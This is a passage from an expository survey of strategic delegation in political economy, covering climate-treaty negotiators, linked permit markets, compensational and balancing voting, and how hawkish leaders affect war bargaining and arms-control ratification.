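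A greener politician can also help a country keep its promises. Harstad notes that other governments may cut their own contributions if they expect a less green leader to break the agreement. Voters might therefore prefer a reluctant negotiator but a greener agency to carry out the agreement.

### Linking permit markets

Under a permit system, a government issues a limited number of pollution permits, which firms can trade. If two countries link their markets, firms can buy permits from whichever country can cut emissions more cheaply. Each government still decides how many permits to issue, which gives voters a new reason to elect someone less green than themselves.

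In Habla and Winkler's 2017 model, each unit of emissions does the same harm, so voters choose politicians who share their views when countries have separate permit markets. When the markets are linked, voters choose less green politicians because, if one country issues more permits, the common price falls and the other country issues fewer. A country that sells permits also earns more by issuing extra ones, and a country that buys them benefits from the lower price.

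The formulas from their model show what happens if the two countries in the main example link their markets without agreeing on how many permits to issue. If one country's politician values abatement at one unit less than before, that country issues 1.5 more permits and the other issues 0.5 fewer. Both electorates then choose politicians with a value of about 6.7. Total abatement falls from 20 to 13.3 units, and each median voter's payoff falls from 150 to 111. This is the least favourable case for linking, because identical countries gain nothing from trading permits. If the countries' costs differ, the savings from trade may or may not make up for the loss.

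Habla and Winkler offer this as a new explanation for how few countries had linked their markets. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway had joined the EU's system, and California and Québec had linked theirs in 2014. But they list simpler explanations from earlier research, such as unequal ambition, competing domestic goals, objections to sending money abroad and the difficulty of coordinating regulators. These would discourage linking even if every politician shared the median voter's views.

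### Narrow and deep or broad and shallow

Countries must also decide whether to join a treaty. An ambitious treaty requires a lot of abatement from its members, so many countries stay out and rely on the abatement of others. Suppose there are many countries, each of which values a unit of abatement at 10, as in the earlier example. If a treaty requires members to count the benefit to all members, each of m members abates 10m units. The third country to join breaks even. For a fourth, joining would bring extra abatement worth 600 but cost 750, so the treaty stops at three members.

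A treaty that requires less of each country can attract more members. Researchers therefore describe a choice between narrow but deep agreements and broad but shallow ones. *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement* by Cole, Lake and Zissimos (2026) attributes part of this trade-off to domestic politics. Deeper commitments provoke more resistance at home, so governments do better to let a deep treaty take effect with fewer ratifications.

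In *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, Spycher and Winkler (2020) argue that delegation can remove the trade-off. Suppose a treaty between two of the countries counts only half of the benefit to its members. If their politicians value abatement at 10, each country abates 10 units. If both electorates choose politicians who value it at 20, each country abates 20, which is the best result for their voters. Voters want greener politicians because the treaty fixes how abatement depends on the politicians' views, so a greener politician commits the other member to abate more as well. When delegates bargain over side payments, by contrast, a greener politician commits his own country to pay.

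The effect on membership depends on whether countries decide to join before they choose their politicians or leave that decision to the politicians. If countries decide first, few join, because they know that voters will turn any modest treaty into an ambitious one. If the politicians decide, a sufficiently modest treaty can attract every country. These politicians care so much about pollution that they cut it as far as the voters ideally want, even under modest terms. Spycher and Winkler derive this second result for identical countries, in a model where everyone knows how much each politician cares.

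### Treaties and the next election

In these models, voters choose the negotiator before the talks begin. But a government already in office can also design a treaty to help it win the next election. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) use this idea in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* to explain why so many environmental agreements lack effective enforcement.

Suppose the median voter values the cost of complying with a treaty at 6, while a green party values it at 4 and a brown party at 8. If the penalty for breaking the treaty is 9, both parties would comply, and if it is 3, neither would, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either party. If the penalty is 7, only the green party would comply, which is what the median voter wants, so this treaty helps a green government win re-election. If the penalty is 5, the green party would still comply, but the median voter would rather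 pay the penalty, so this weaker treaty helps a brown government.

So both governments have reason to sign treaties that their electoral opponents would treat differently. These treaties are weak, but also more ambitious than the governments would sign if they weren't facing an election. Battaglini and Harstad compared these predictions with environmental treaties that a large panel of countries signed over 40 years, and they call the supporting evidence preliminary.

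Spycher (2026), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, finds that elections constrain green governments more than brown ones. In her model of a treaty between two countries, a green government has to scale back its ambitions severely to get the agreement ratified at home, while a brown government has more freedom and can shift abatement to the other country. Voters' interest in strategic delegation gives brown governments an advantage, and greater polarisation strengthens these effects. The model suggests that even people who don't share a brown government's views on the environment may vote for it because of the terms it can obtain abroad.

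### Little evidence from real elections

There is almost no direct field evidence that voters choose less green politicians to get better terms from other countries. Researchers have derived this behaviour from models and illustrated it with a few appointments. Habla and Winkler mention Miguel Arias Cañete, a centre-right politician whose family had been in the oil business and who became the EU's climate commissioner in 2014. Arvaniti and Habla mention two of President Trump's nominees for environmental posts, one of them a coal lobbyist. Voters chose none of these people directly. A president who nominates people who share his views is also not delegating strategically.

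Roelfsema notes that Norway sharply reduced its use of gases that damage the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol required it, and that American states tend to follow neighbours with strict environmental standards. These policies fit his prediction that countries acting alone may not race to the bottom. They don't show that voters elected politicians greener than themselves, because Norwegians may simply have wanted to protect the ozone layer.

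The models also make the demanding assumption that voters can judge how a candidate would change a foreign government's position, and that they care enough about this for it to outweigh taxes, jobs and fuel prices. Researchers can't tell from a vote for a brown candidate whether the voter wanted cheaper petrol or a better treaty. Laboratory experiments, such as one by Milinski and colleagues with elected climate negotiators, avoid some of these difficulties but can't show what happens in national elections.

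A field test would need to measure how much voters and the politicians they elect care about pollution. If the bargaining models are right, the politicians should become less green relative to their voters when a country enters treaty talks, particularly if the treaty may include side payments. Politicians whose offices have no part in the talks should show no such shift.

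## Voting for parties more extreme than oneself when power is shared

Voters who elect a less green negotiator gain only if another country gives way to him. But when several parties share power, policy is a compromise between them, and a party more extreme than a moderate voter can pull that compromise towards her own position. She can therefore gain from backing such a party even if no other party changes its behaviour.

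Compensational voting means voting for a party more extreme than oneself because power-sharing will moderate its policy. The resulting policy is an average of the parties' positions, so the party can shift it without intimidating anyone, unlike Schelling's tough delegate. Besley and Coate's cooperative legislature had a similar effect on voters when it averaged two representatives' preferences.

### How averaging rewards an extreme vote

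Suppose policy runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, and is the average of the parties' positions, weighted by their influence. A voter at 6 is considering a party with a weight of 0.3, and the other parties average 5. If her party stands at p, policy is

0.3p + 0.7 × 5

Suppose a voter wants policy at 6, and policy is the average of the parties' positions, weighted by their influence. If her party has 30% of the influence and the other parties average 5, a party that shares her views brings policy only to 5.3. To bring it to 6, the party has to stand at about 8.3. It would need to stand at 7 if it had half of the influence, and at 10 if it had a fifth. If it governed alone, she would want it at 6.

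A party can still be too extreme for the voter. In the main example, a party at 10 would bring policy to 6.5, which is further right than she wants.

Voters on the other side can do the same. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, two groups of voters want policy at 4 and 6, and each has a party with half the influence over policy. If each party shares its voters' views, policy is 5. If the second group switches to a party at 8, policy moves to 6, and the first group can bring it back to 4 by choosing a party at 0. The second group then switches to a party at 10, which returns policy to 5. Neither group has gained, and policy stays moderate only as long as the two parties keep sharing power.

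### A voter who cares about closeness and policy

Voters may also dislike supporting a party they disagree with, whatever it does for policy. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, combined the two motives. In her model, a voter at v judges a party at p by

−β(v − p)² + (1 − β)[(v − P₀)² − (v − P)²]

where P is policy and P₀ is what policy would be if the party did not exist. The first term penalises the party for its distance from her. The second rewards it for bringing policy closer to her. Kedar imagines a German voter who asks herself what environmental policy would look like without the Greens. The weight β is 1 if only closeness matters and approaches 0 if only the effect on policy matters. The full model also allows for how much voters care about issues and for their background, such as age and education.

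To see what β means for a vote, suppose a left-wing party stands at 3 with half the influence, a moderate party at 6 with 30% and a right-wing party at 9 with 20%. Policy is then 5.1. Without the moderate party it would be 4.7, and without the right-wing party only 4.1. So the right-wing party does more for a voter who finds policy too left-wing, although it is smaller. Under Kedar's formula, voters to the right of these points prefer it to the moderate party:

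| Weight on closeness (β) | Voters who prefer the right-wing party to the moderate one |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 7.5 |
| 0.83 | above 7.4 |
| 0.54 | above 7.1 |

The last two weights are Kedar's estimates for Britain and the Netherlands. If β were close to 0, voters above about 5.7 would choose the right-wing party, those below it would choose the left-wing party, and nobody would vote for the moderate one.

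Even a weight as low as the Dutch one therefore changes few votes in this example. It also has little effect on where a voter would most like a party to stand. The voter at 6 in the first example would want the party at about 6.2 instead of 8.3. When that party moves a full unit away from her, policy moves by only 0.3 of a unit, so closeness matters most even when β is near one half.

### Evidence from four democracies

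Kedar expected voters to compensate more where parties share more power. She compared Norway and the Netherlands, where parties usually have to bargain after an election, with Britain and Canada, where one party can usually govern alone. She used voter surveys from around the elections of 1987 in Britain, 1989 in Norway, 1997 in Canada and 1998 in the Netherlands. Respondents reported their own positions, where they thought the parties stood and how they had voted.

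She measured each party's influence by its share of seats, its share of votes, or an average that put three quarters of the weight on seats and the rest on ministries. These are her estimates of β:

| Measure of influence | Netherlands | Norway | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 0.543 | 0.674 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Votes | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.613 | 0.730 |
| Seats and ministries | 0.597 | 0.782 | 0.880 | 0.849 |

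Dutch voters put clearly less weight on closeness than British or Canadian voters did. Norway mostly fits the pattern, but its margins of error often overlap with those of Britain and Canada, and its estimate on the vote measure is higher than Canada's.

In all four countries, Kedar could reject the hypothesis that voters consider only how close a party's positions are to their own. This result is less expected in Britain, where the winner can carry out its programme with little compromise. She suggests that opposition parties still affect policy there by putting issues on the agenda and forcing their rivals to adapt. She may be right, but then finding some compensational voting under single-party government can't count against the theory, so the difference between countries is the more important test.

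This difference held in most of Kedar's checks, including using a different formula for distance and using voters' ratings of parties instead of their votes. It disappeared when she replaced each respondent's view of where the parties stood with the average view. Kedar defends the original measure because voters act on their own beliefs. She also argues that people tend to see a party they support as closer to themselves, which should make compensational voting harder to find. Both points are reasonable, but the result still depends on which measure is used, and the four countries differ in many ways besides how their parties share power.

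Kedar's 2009 book, *Voting for Policy, Not Parties*, extends the comparison to fourteen democracies. It also applies the argument to presidential systems and to the German states, where voters can use their vote for one office to offset power held in another.

### Do voters want an effect on policy or a clear stand?

Political scientists already had another explanation for moderate voters who support extreme parties. In directional voting, a theory developed by George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald, a voter judges a party by which side of an issue it takes and how strongly. In the simplest version, a party's score is the voter's distance from a neutral point multiplied by the party's distance from it, and the score is negative if they are on opposite sides. If the neutral point is 5, a voter at 6 gives a party at 8 a score of 3 and a party at 6 a score of 1. She prefers the party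 at 8 because it takes a stronger stand, and she would prefer it even if the party had no influence on policy.

The two theories often predict the same vote, but they differ when the other parties stand to the voter's right. If the others average 7 instead of 5, a compensational voter at 6 wants the party with a weight of 0.3 to stand at about 3.7, which would bring policy back to 6. A directional voter still wants a party on the right.

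Kedar also argues that compensational voting, unlike directional voting, should vary with how far parties share power. A voter exactly at the neutral point should be indifferent between parties if she votes directionally, but she may have a strong preference if she cares about the effect on policy. Compensational voting requires some thought about what happens after an election. Directional voting is a more emotional response to symbols, and supporters of directional theory expect it to be less common among politically sophisticated voters.

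In separate work on the Netherlands, Kedar found that better educated voters and those less attached to a party compensated more. This finding and the difference between countries favour her explanation. But her formal tests compared the mixture of motives with closeness alone, so they do not rule out directional voting. Earlier studies comparing closeness with direction gave mixed results. A more decisive test would follow the same voters when a change in the expected coalition moves policy from one side of them to the other.

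### Balancing a president or a chancellor

Balancing means voting for one party for one office to offset the other party's control of another. Morris Fiorina used the idea to explain why different parties often control the American presidency and Congress, and Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal used it to explain why presidents' parties do badly at midterm elections. Voters may also split their tickets because of local spending, but balancing requires only that they want a policy between the two parties' positions.

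Suppose the Democrats stand at 2 and the Republicans at 8, and the president has 60% of the influence on policy and Congress has 40%. This gives four possible policies:

| President | Republican Congress | Democratic Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 8 | 5.6 |
| Democratic | 4.4 | 2 |

In a presidential year, a voter at 6 doesn't know who will win the presidency. If each candidate has an even chance, a Republican Congress leaves policy 1.8 units from her on average and a Democratic one leaves it 2.2 units away, so she votes Republican for Congress. Two years later, if the president is a Republican, a Democratic Congress would bring policy to 5.6, so she switches to the Democrats, as does everyone else between 5.6 and 6.8. If the president is a Democrat, voters between 3.2 and 4.4 switch to the Republicans.

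The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 22 midterms before 2026, as Bos and Judd (2026) note in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, and it lost seats again in November 2026. By 22 November, the Democrats had flipped 47 Republican-held seats and had about 56% of the House vote to the Republicans' 42%, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026).

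The pattern fits balancing, but voters may also be judging the president's record. Scripps News' *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans* (2026) attributes the 2026 result to frustration over affordability, rising petrol prices and the war in Iran. The Democrats' lead was 14 points, compared with less than 10 in 2018 under the same president. Balancing alone does not explain that difference unless voters thought his policies had become more extreme. Other explanations for the pattern include lower turnout among the president's supporters and the loss of a popular presidential candidate at the top of the ticket.

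In Germany, too, the party that holds the chancellorship tends to lose ground in the state elections that follow. Kedar reports that partisanship and the economy explain part of the loss, and that the evidence for balancing remains after allowing for differences in turnout. Because the German states hold elections at different times, researchers can observe many more elections after each change of chancellor than American midterms allow. But voters may also use a state election to punish a chancellor who has disappointed them.

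Comparing midterms after expected and surprising presidential results can separate the two motives. If everyone expects a Republican to win the presidency, the voter at 6 already votes Democratic for Congress in the presidential year, so she has no reason to switch at the midterm. Balancing should therefore cause larger midterm losses after a surprising result, while losses caused by anger about petrol prices should not depend on what voters expected two years earlier.

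### When a moderate representative does better

In Kedar's model, policy is an average, but legislatures usually vote on particular bills. When they do, the kind of representative voters should want depends on who writes the bills and whether the representative's presence changes them.

John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn (2019) studied representatives who vote on options that others have set. Suppose policy is now at 4 and a bill would move it to 7. A voter at 6 wants the bill to pass. A representative at 9 would vote for it and one at 5 would vote against it, so she does better with the one at 9, even though the one at 5 is closer to her. If the bill would instead move policy from 5 to 10, she would want it to fail, and only the representative at 5 would vote against it. If she expects bills like the first, she may therefore prefer a distant representative on her own side to a nearer one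 towards the centre, though she would still be happiest with one who shared her views exactly.

In *Representation in Collective Policymaking* (Gibbs and Judd, 2024), the representative can make proposals, and other members can change theirs in response. As in Klumpp's model, a randomly chosen member proposes a policy, but if a majority rejects it, bargaining continues, and nobody gets anything until a proposal passes. The member in the middle accepts a proposal if she likes it at least as much as waiting for the next one. A moderate representative makes waiting more attractive to her, because he may be the next to propose. Extremists on both sides then have to moderate their proposals to win her vote.

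Their formulas show the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose the middle member is at 5 and a round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 5%. Two opposing extremists each make a quarter of the proposals, the representative makes a fifth, and other members at 5 make the rest. If the voter at 6 elects a representative at 8.3, the extremists can pass policies as extreme as 1.3 and 8.7. If she elects one at 5.5, they can go only as far as 1.9 and 8.1.

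The representative at 5.5 is the best choice for her. He restrains the extremists only slightly more than someone at 6 would, but his own proposals are barely worse for her. She would want someone still closer to the centre if the extremists made more of the proposals.

Gibbs and Judd find that nobody strictly prefers a representative more extreme than herself. Most people want one closer to the centre, although very extreme people may be equally happy with any extremist on their side.

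The models differ in what a representative does and in whether others respond to him:

| Model | How policy is made | Do others adjust to the representative? | Effect of an extreme representative on a moderate voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedar | Weighted average of positions | No | Can pull the average towards her |
| Patty and Penn | Votes on options set by others | No | May vote for changes she wants and a centrist would reject |
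| Gibbs and Judd | Proposals until a majority accepts one | Yes | Lets extremists on both sides pass more |

The voting rule also affects whom voters choose. Gibbs and Judd cite a 2017 model by Kang in which members accept or reject a single offer, which needs more than a simple majority to pass. A voter may then want a representative more extreme than herself, because the other members will need his vote. This is close to the argument for a tough delegate.

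Kedar's model may suit a coalition that divides ministries between its parties, and Gibbs and Judd's may suit a legislature that must agree on an urgent bill. The models also answer different questions, since Kedar describes how voters appear to judge parties and Gibbs and Judd work out which representative would serve someone best if everyone foresaw the bargaining. Voters could follow a simple averaging rule even when a moderate would get them a better result.

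### Midterm losses without strategic voters

Bos and Judd's explanation of midterm losses depends instead on the parties. In their model, two parties each nominate a candidate for a single seat. The winner then bargains with two party extremists and a centrist who must consent to every policy. As in Gibbs and Judd's model, a moderate winner makes the centrist more willing to hold out, which restrains both extremists.

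The president's power consists of his party's extremist making a larger share of the proposals. A moderate nominee would help the president's party win the seat but would also restrain the president. The opposition wants to restrain him, so it has more reason to nominate a moderate. The opposition is therefore more likely to win in a district without a clear partisan lean.

In one example, the president's side makes 40% of the proposals and the opposing extremist makes 10%. The president's party wins a centrist district 30% of the time at a midterm. In a presidential year, each party wins the district half the time if both are equally likely to win the White House. A party with a 75% chance of winning the presidency wins the district 40% of the time. It has already become less willing to nominate a moderate, so if it wins the presidency, its chances in the district fall by 10 points at the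 midterm instead of 20.

These percentages stay the same if voters ignore the bargaining and choose the nearer candidate. Both parties then nominate more extreme candidates, because voters reward moderation less, but one party still has more reason to moderate than the other. So even a midterm loss caused by the division of power does not show that voters are deliberately balancing.

Voters' understanding of how their representative affects policy matters more in districts that lean towards one party. In the same example, the left-wing party wins a strongly left-leaning district about 83% of the time, whoever is president, but only half the time if voters judge candidates just by how close their positions are to their own. The party does better when voters understand that if the right-wing party moves further left to win them over, its candidate also moves away from the centrist and makes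 it easier for extremists to pass their policies.

The model covers a single open seat, so it does not predict how many seats a party will lose nationally. It implies that the division of power should hurt the president's party most in districts without a clear lean. A national swing against an unpopular president would also flip many of these seats, because they are the easiest to flip, so a list of lost seats is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

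The candidates' positions would be better evidence. If voters are balancing, some should switch sides at a midterm even when the candidates are no more extreme than before. If Bos and Judd are right, the president's party should nominate less moderate candidates in competitive districts than it would if the presidency were undecided. Their argument assumes that parties choose their candidates with later bargaining in mind, but in American elections primary voters often choose them.

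## Hawkish leaders, bargaining and war

Countries that can't agree may go to war, whereas parties can hold another vote on a policy. A leader who is more willing to fight than his citizens may win concessions that a moderate would not, like the tough delegate in a house sale. But a war destroys wealth that both countries already have, while each side in a failed sale loses only what it would have gained.

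Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, studied which leaders countries would choose. They define political bias as a leader's share of the country's gains from a war, divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A general who would keep 10% of the plunder but owns only 5% of the wealth at risk has a bias of 2. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased, because he weighs a war as the whole country would.

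Non-monetary gains, such as glory, power or a better chance of re-election, can also raise a leader's bias. His bias can be below 1 if, for example, he would lose office after a defeat but gain little from a victory.

### When a leader wants war

In the model, a war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, whoever wins. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. If the two countries have wealth w₁ and w₂, and country 1 wins with probability p, its leader wants to attack when

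B₁ × p × G × w₂ > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w₁

where B₁ is his bias. The left side is the expected gain, multiplied by his bias, and the right side is the expected loss.

Suppose both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 20% of the loser's. The expected gain is 10, from an even chance of taking 20. The expected loss is 20, from the certain cost of 10 and an even chance of losing another 20. An unbiased leader doesn't attack, because his country would lose 10 on average. A leader with a bias of B counts the gain as 10B but the loss still as 20, so he attacks only if B exceeds 2.

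A poor country has less to lose from war. If its wealth is 40 and its chance of winning is still even, it expects to gain 10 and lose 8, so even an unbiased leader would attack. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, puzzled over why weak countries sometimes start wars with strong ones. Jackson and Morelli answer that the weak country's leader may be biased, or that wealth may have little effect on who wins. If each country's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, an unbiased leader never wants war.

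### Paying to avoid a war

A threatened country can offer money, territory or some other concession. In the example with equal countries, an unbiased leader's country would lose 10 on average from a war, so he would concede up to 10 to avoid it.

A leader with a bias of 4 counts the expected gain from attacking as 40 and the expected loss as 20, so the war is worth 20 to him. He also values any payment at four times its amount, so a payment of 5 is enough to buy him off. The table shows the results for other leaders.

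| Leader's bias | Least he would accept not to attack | Most he would pay to avoid an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not want to attack | 10 |
| 1.5 | does not want to attack | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | would rather fight |
| 10 | 8 | would rather fight |

If both leaders want war, no payment can prevent it. If only country 1's leader does, a payment can prevent it as long as

C / G ≥ (1 − p)(B₁B₂ − 1) / (1 + B₁w₂/w₁)

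When both leaders are unbiased, B₁B₂ is 1 and the right side is zero, so some payment can always prevent war. Jackson and Morelli call this the unbiased peace and offer it as a new explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democracies tend to have less biased leaders.

These results assume that a leader who accepts a payment then keeps the peace. If he can break his word, a larger payment may be worse than a smaller one. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner takes only 10% of the loser's wealth, and a leader with a bias of 4 threatens an unbiased one. The unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war. But if a payment of 10 raised the biased leader's chance of winning to 75%, he would take the money and still attack. A payment of 8 would keep the peace if it hardly changed his chance of winning.

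### Why voters might want a biased leader

If countries can't make payments, a voter who weighs war as the country does wants an unbiased leader, because he will decide as she would. If they can make binding payments, she may gain from a leader who wants war more than she does. In the example with equal countries, suppose each electorate chooses between a leader with a bias of 1 and one with a bias of 4.

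| Bias of leader 1 | Bias of leader 2 | Outcome | Country 1's gain | Country 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | country 2 pays 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | 4 | war | −10 | −10 |

Each country wants to be the only one with a hawk. Once country 1 has elected one, country 2 does better to keep its unbiased leader and give up 5 than to elect a hawk too and lose 10. Game theorists call this a Hawk-Dove game. With the two competing firms, by contrast, each owner gained by offering a sales bonus whatever the other did.

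Jackson and Morelli show that when payments are binding and either side could win a war, there is always an equilibrium without war. In every such equilibrium, at least one country has a leader with a bias above 1. If one country chooses its leader first and the other sees the choice, the first country picks the most biased leader who will still avoid war.

The model can also have equilibria that end in war. Suppose the winner takes 40% of the loser's wealth and both countries have leaders with a bias of 10. Each leader would attack unless paid 17, but even an unbiased rival would pay only 10. Neither country can prevent war by electing an unbiased leader, so neither has a reason to change leaders, although war costs each of them 10 on average. Jackson and Morelli consider these equilibria less reasonable, since each country chooses such a biased leader only because it expects the other to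 do so.

Their explanation of peace between democracies requires democratic leaders to be fairly unbiased, but in their model voters have a reason to elect biased ones.

### What limits the bias

In the main example, where the winner takes 20%, an unbiased rival can buy off any leader, however biased. Attacking would bring the leader's country an expected gain of 10. Even a leader who ignored the losses entirely would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 instead, and the rival is willing to pay that much.

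The rival leader's bias may set the limit. If his bias is 1.5, he will pay no more than 5, so a leader with a bias above 4 would take his country to war. A larger prize also sets a limit. When the winner takes 40%, an unbiased rival still pays at most 10. A leader with a bias of 3 demands exactly 10, and a more biased one demands more than the rival will pay.

Voters may not know how large the prize will be when they choose a leader. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner will take either 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth, and the rival's leader is unbiased. A leader with a bias of 3 is paid 10 if the prize is 40%, but goes to war if it is 60%. A leader with a bias of 2 always avoids war, and is paid 5 if the prize is 40% and 10 if it is 60%. On average, an unbiased voter does better with the more biased leader if the smaller prize is more than 80% likely. She may therefore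 knowingly accept some risk of a war she doesn't want.

Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In their version, war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay, so years of peace under a hawkish leader don't show that he was a safe choice. A country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and if power is unevenly distributed, it may even select one who eventually leads it into war. Krainin and Slinkman suggest that especially disadvantaged rebel groups might choose aggressive leaders for the same reason.

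Jackson and Morelli also assume that each country knows the other's strength and how biased the other's leader is. A foreign government that thinks a hawkish leader is bluffing has no reason to pay him.

### A hawk who can make peace

Voters who want peace may also elect a hawk because opponents at home would find it harder to accuse him of weakness for pursuing it. Richard Nixon, a strong anti-communist, visited China in 1972 and began to repair relations with its communist government. "Only Nixon could go to China" became a saying because people assumed that a dove would have been more open to that accusation. Such a hawk is useful for his influence on people at home, while Jackson and Morelli's hawk puts pressure on the other country.

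Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain the advantage with a model of arms control. A president knows whether the other country will keep its side of a treaty, but most senators don't. Each politician judges military spending by

(1 − m₁) + g × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of their resources that the two countries spend on their forces. The first term is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing over, and g is higher for more hawkish politicians.

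Suppose both countries spend 10% and a treaty would cut this to 5%. The table applies the formula to two presidents.

| President | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only his own country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.4) | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |
| Dove (g = 0.225) | 1.013 | 1.063 | 1.025 |

When a hawkish leader signs a treaty, senators can infer that it is safe, because he wants it only if the other country will comply. They can't infer this from a dove's signature, since he would rather cut spending even if the other country cheats.

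A dovish president can get round this by winning the support of a senator who specialises in defence and knows as much as he does. He may have to promise her more spending on forces that the treaty doesn't cover. If she is hawkish enough, her endorsement still reassures other senators, even when they know what he promised her for it. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. On their account, a dovish president could also have gone to China, but he would have had to concede more politically.

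They compared two pairs of treaties with Moscow. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush got theirs ratified easily. Barack Obama won ratification of the New START treaty by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar deal over the SALT II treaty, but a series of crises made senators more suspicious of the Soviet Union, and the concessions needed to win their votes became too great.

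The comparison fits the theory, but it covers only four treaties, and Carter's failure depended partly on Soviet behaviour. The comparison is also stronger evidence about senators than about voters. Kreps and colleagues cite a survey taken just before the New START vote, in which 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used a series of survey experiments on public reactions to show that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, reports that the public disapproved of conciliation far more when it came from a dove. A key reason was that people saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate and a conciliatory dove as an extreme pacifist.

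Goldfien (2025) notes in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that research on peacemaking has emphasised hawks' advantages. But peace also requires the other country to respond, and its government may suspect that a known hawk is setting a trap. The advantage at home also depends on hawks making peace only occasionally, because people would stop thinking of them as hawks if they did so routinely.

### Why leaders do not always appoint hawks

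A leader can also try to look tougher by appointing a hawkish official. Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, recalled that Obama kept him in the post largely to show foreigners that American resolve had not weakened.

But a president can ignore or dismiss an official, just as a principal can rewrite a delegate's contract during the talks. Malis therefore asks how such an official could deter anyone. In his model, the official knows more than the leader about whether a fight is worthwhile. Even a biased official can influence the leader if her knowledge makes her advice better than the leader's own judgement.

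For example, suppose fighting is the right decision in half of all crises, and the official always knows when it is. She has a 20% chance of being a hawk who recommends fighting every time. A leader who follows her advice fights in 60% of crises instead of 50%, which discourages foreign governments from challenging him, but in 10% of crises he fights when he shouldn't.

A leader whose own judgement is right 70% of the time should follow his hawkish adviser, but one who is right 90% of the time should ignore her when she recommends fighting and he disagrees, because she is then more likely to be wrong than he is. Experienced leaders therefore gain less from appointing hawks.

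Hawkish officials can also lose a leader votes. A moderate from a hawkish party wants voters to see that he is not an extremist, which is harder if his adviser keeps persuading him to fight. More generally, Malis finds that if a leader starts with a loyal, unbiased official, any change that improves deterrence also leads to worse decisions in a crisis, makes it harder for voters to tell moderate leaders from extreme ones, or both.

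Leaders from dovish parties have a further reason to appoint someone from outside their party. If the appointee is willing to resign in protest, a dovish leader who would otherwise back down may fight to avoid the embarrassment of a resignation. Foreign governments know this, which makes them easier to deter. Under a hawkish leader, the threat of resignation discourages unnecessary fighting and so weakens deterrence.

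Malis compared these predictions with data on the defence ministers of 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. He used party manifestos to class each party as hawkish or dovish relative to others in the same election.

| Defence minister | Under a leader from a dovish party | Under a leader from a hawkish party |
|---|---|---|
| From a hawkish party | 24% | 74% |
| From a dovish party | 46% | 9% |
| Independent | 19% | 6% |

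Doves appointed ministers from the other side more than twice as often as hawks did. The difference is larger in the United States. Between 1947 and 2024, Democratic presidents had Republican defence secretaries for 17 of their 37 years in office, while Republican presidents appointed no Democrats to the post in their 40 years.

This pattern fits the model but doesn't show that deterrence was the reason. A dovish leader may appoint a hawk to protect himself from criticism at home, and parties in a coalition government bargain over ministries. The best kind of official also depends on the job. Malis contrasts his results with a 2017 model by David Lindsey, in which leaders have reason to choose dovish ambassadors, who communicate directly with a foreign government.

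### Do voters choose hawks for their bargaining power?

There is good evidence that voters turn to hawks when they feel threatened, but it doesn't show that they do so to gain bargaining power. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, compared election results across Israeli localities and found that a terrorist attack in a locality raised support there for the right-wing bloc.

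A tougher prime minister would bargain for the whole country. If voters wanted him for that reason, an attack in one town should not change how its residents vote much more than it changes how others vote, so the local effect suggests fear or anger. But a strategic motive is still possible, because people who have just lived through an attack may care more about deterring the next one.

Iran's 2021 presidential election fits the bargaining argument more closely. *In the Shadow of Elections* describes how Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a hawk who insisted on more sanctions relief in return for reviving the nuclear agreement. Some of his supporters may well have expected him to get better terms. But the American withdrawal from the original agreement had already strengthened hardliners, and Iran's Guardian Council had barred most of his prominent rivals from running.

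Countries may also elect hawks because the world has become more dangerous, which makes it hard to tell whether the leader or the danger causes a later conflict. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019), in *Is There a War Party?*, address this by studying very close presidential elections, in which chance largely decides who wins. This is a good way to learn whether the winning party affects the risk of conflict. But it sets aside voters' reasons for their choice, so it can't show whether they wanted a hawk for his bargaining power.

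## Laboratory tests of whom people choose to bargain for them

Researchers can't tell from an election result why people voted for a hawk. In a laboratory, they set how much money each outcome is worth, so they can work out whether a tough delegate should earn people more and then see whether people choose one. The players are mostly students and the sums are small, but these experiments record the choice of delegate directly.

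### Delegates who make or answer an offer

In Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum game, proposers gained from using a delegate, whether they had to use one or could choose to. The gain can't have come from commitment, because the rules already bind a proposer to his offer. If he offers $2 out of $10 in person, he can't raise the offer later, so the responder gets $2 or nothing. She faces the same choice if a delegate offers her $2.

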